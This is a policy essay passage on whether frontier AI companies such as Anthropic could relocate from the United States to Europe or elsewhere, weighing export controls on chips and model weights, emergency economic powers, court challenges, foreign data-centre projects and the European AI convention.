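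In a letter to Virkkunen that became public on 28 June, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital. In Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he acknowledges that people would doubt whether this was possible but doesn't explain how to do it. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) lists the possibilities he left open, including a European subsidiary, data storage in Europe and a shareholding.

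Neither Virkkunen's office nor Anthropic had responded publicly by 29 June. The controls ended the next day, which removed the immediate reason for the invitation.

Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democratic politician, had made a similar proposal in March, after the Pentagon dispute. He suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a new base for Anthropic, along with European investors and a guaranteed partnership with European governments. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment then either. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told DW for *AI* (2026) that he liked the idea but thought it unrealistic, because the company depends on American investors, cloud providers and capital markets. He preferred a joint laboratory in Europe.

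Most of the arrangements Pröll might have had in mind would not have kept the two models running in Europe that June. The licence requirement covered their export, re-export and transfer, so it would have applied to a copy on a server in Vienna, whoever owned the server, and a shareholding would not have changed that. Europe could have counted on access only if Anthropic had already left the United States, with its weights, computers and senior staff beyond the US government's reach.

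### What a developer would have to take with it

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a company that leaves the United States to escape the government's leverage. The company couldn't keep renting computers from American cloud providers, because the government could act through them. It would therefore have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, above all its model weights.

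The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Taking a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if nobody sells it, and the executive branch can tighten the rules without a vote in Congress. Smuggling would not work at this scale, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions from highly visible data centres.

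The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers money and intellectual property. If the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly need a foreign landlord, bank or government partner, which would bring it under the act.

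Other companies would have to obey the same orders. An American bank, shipper or cloud provider that helped the move would be breaking the law, and a foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States could be too. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the government could press them to stop supplying the company with new chips. The company could not keep its plans secret, since hundreds or thousands of employees would have to take part.

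The owners could abandon everything and start again abroad with their private money. Redwood thinks they would then lose their competitive position unless they were already far ahead, because they would have no weights and few chips. It concludes that the government would probably block a departure, and that threatening to relocate is therefore not a credible bargaining tactic.

A rough calculation supports that conclusion even for someone who thinks the US government would probably let a company leave. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Suppose a company of that size sees a one-in-ten chance that the government would block its departure, and that a blocked departure would destroy half its value. The legal risk, R in the earlier test of when a move pays, is then about $48 billion (965 × 0.5 × 0.1).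 Over five years, a rule would have to cost the company almost $10 billion a year before leaving made sense, nearly 500 times the $20 million that the first section assumed for compliance. If the chance of a block were one in two, the rule would have to cost $48 billion a year.

### Lenient chip exports and gradual expansion

One reason to doubt Redwood is that the US government has often allowed chip exports, even to China, so it may seem unlikely to stop an American company from moving to Canada.

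Redwood replies that selling chips abroad differs from letting a company leave. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, and officials can defend them as a way of keeping foreigners dependent on American technology. A departing company would take much of that away. The government can also stop chip sales whenever it likes, but it can't easily make a company come back.

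The June order supports Redwood's view. The administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China, yet it stopped British and Austrian customers from using a chatbot. Dean Ball, a former official in that administration, wrote on X that he had no words for the combination. Chip policy is therefore a poor guide to how Washington treats models and the companies that make them. The episode is also some evidence against Redwood's view, because a government this changeable might let a well-connected company leave.

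A better objection is that a developer could leave gradually, by putting its new computers abroad and letting the old ones go out of date at home. Redwood mostly pictures a sudden departure. If a developer has all its computing power in the United States today, doubles the total every year and builds half of each year's additions abroad, it will have a quarter of its computing abroad after one year and 44 per cent after three, without moving any existing chips. This wouldn't have broken the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, which would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States.

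A developer that left the United States would also need American permission for new chips. An American developer with a large site in Malaysia would lose its exemption from the November 2026 licence rule if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. Expanding abroad is easiest for a company that stays American, and American export law still covers the chips once they are abroad.

The government has much less power over people. Anyone can resign and join a foreign company, and former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded France's Mistral. The June order may have encouraged such departures, because it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they were working on. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would lead many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.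 If they are right, Washington can keep its companies from leaving and still lose some of its lead.

### Would the courts allow it?

Nobody knows how far these powers would survive a challenge, and the answer may differ for each thing the government tries to control.

Its weakest case is probably the one it made in June. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

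The Commerce Department could answer that a rival with ordinary access can distil a model by training another one on its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count giving someone the program as a release. Another problem is that the letter applied to the citizens of every country but relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Rozenshtein is a little more generous to the government. He thinks some answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, though that wouldn't obviously justify a ban on all foreign use.

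A developer leaving the country would have to copy its weights abroad. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. There has been no standing control on weights since the Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but BIS could impose a control by letter, as it did in June. So the government would have a better legal case for stopping a departure than it had for cutting off foreign customers.

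The US government's emergency powers are less secure. Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a legal technology company argued in a lawsuit over the June order, filed on 23 June, that models fall within that phrase. A president would also have to identify a threat from abroad, which would be harder if the company were moving to Canada than to China. Courts had recently ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the same act. Redwood considers those rulings irrelevant because a tariff is a tax and blocking a transaction is not. That's plausible, since the act expressly mentions blocking transactions, but AI models and weights are new to judges.

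Even a legally weak order can achieve the government's purpose. Anthropic disputed the June order's basis but complied the same night and negotiated. The controls ended a week after the lawsuit began. A company that tried to leave and won in court a year later would have spent that year with frozen accounts, nervous customers and staff who didn't know which country they would be working in. Congress may remove some of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

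### Where American developers keep their computers

Redwood's argument depends on how much data-centre capacity American developers have abroad. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, though Redwood says it found no good estimates for each frontier company. The best-known foreign plans are in the Gulf, Norway and the United Kingdom, and energy and money figure far more than AI law in the histories of these plans.

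In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and a wealthy government that wants an AI industry. The US government negotiated over the plan and approved of it, and the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. OpenAI needed both governments for the deal, so it was close to the opposite of escaping US jurisdiction.

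Norway attracts data centres because it has a cold climate and, in the north, more hydroelectric power than local customers can use. OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik in July 2025, and Microsoft agreed that September to rent capacity in the same area. Norway's strict declaration under the AI convention evidently didn't deter either company, but this is weak evidence that such declarations don't matter to developers, since the convention was not in force and Norway had no statute to implement it.

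The British plans have gone badly. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nscale, a British data-centre company, and put it on hold the following April, citing the cost of energy and regulation. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found that a planned supercomputer's site was a scaffolding yard.

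Microsoft had a separate agreement to lease computing capacity from Nscale at Loughton, north-east of London, but withdrew from it in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). It withdrew because the site's connection to the electricity grid had been delayed until the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to building there.

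OpenAI's pause is the only one of these cases in which the developer blamed regulation, and there are good reasons to discount that explanation. Britain has no AI safety statute. OpenAI had been lobbying the British government over copyright, so it had something to gain by mentioning regulation. Industrial electricity in Britain is also among the most expensive in the developed world, which would be a problem for a data centre under any AI law.

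### Whose declaration matters

A weak declaration under the AI convention is unlikely to attract American developers while the US government controls whether they can leave. If Ukraine ratified the convention and relied on a voluntary code, an American developer could open an office in Kyiv and perhaps rent some computers there. But it would need American permission to take its weights or a large number of advanced chips, and the US government could still regulate everything it did in the United States. Ukraine's declaration would mainly affect how the developer treated Ukrainian users.

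A declaration by the developers' home state would affect them far more than Norway's. Norway has promised to apply the chapters to private companies, but developers can avoid its rules by not selling there. The United States has signed the convention but has neither ratified it nor declared how it would treat private companies. If it ratified and chose to apply the chapters to them, Congress or the states would need measures covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, including how they design and develop the models they release, and those companies could not avoid the measures by moving elsewhere.

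The United States might also ratify without changing anything for its developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The convention's drafters accept voluntary measures, so the government could probably present that scheme as its "appropriate" response to the risks from private actors. Other parties could complain that the country with the most control over frontier AI had promised the least, but they could do little about it.

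The convention would not restrain the power that Washington used in June either, because the order's stated purpose falls under the convention's national security exemption. The United States could accept every chapter and still switch off a model in Vienna or Oslo. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the United States has no standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The convention would not provide these, because it exempts national security.

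The United States has this much control only because its law covers so much of the chip industry and the banking system. France could not stop Mistral from moving to Ireland, because EU law protects a company's freedom to establish itself in another member state, and it could do little to stop a move to Texas. Another state's lenient declaration might matter more to developers from smaller countries, and the most attractive destination for them would be the United States. But Abbou says that many German AI companies already move there because they can't raise enough money to grow at home, so a lenient American declaration would add little incentive.
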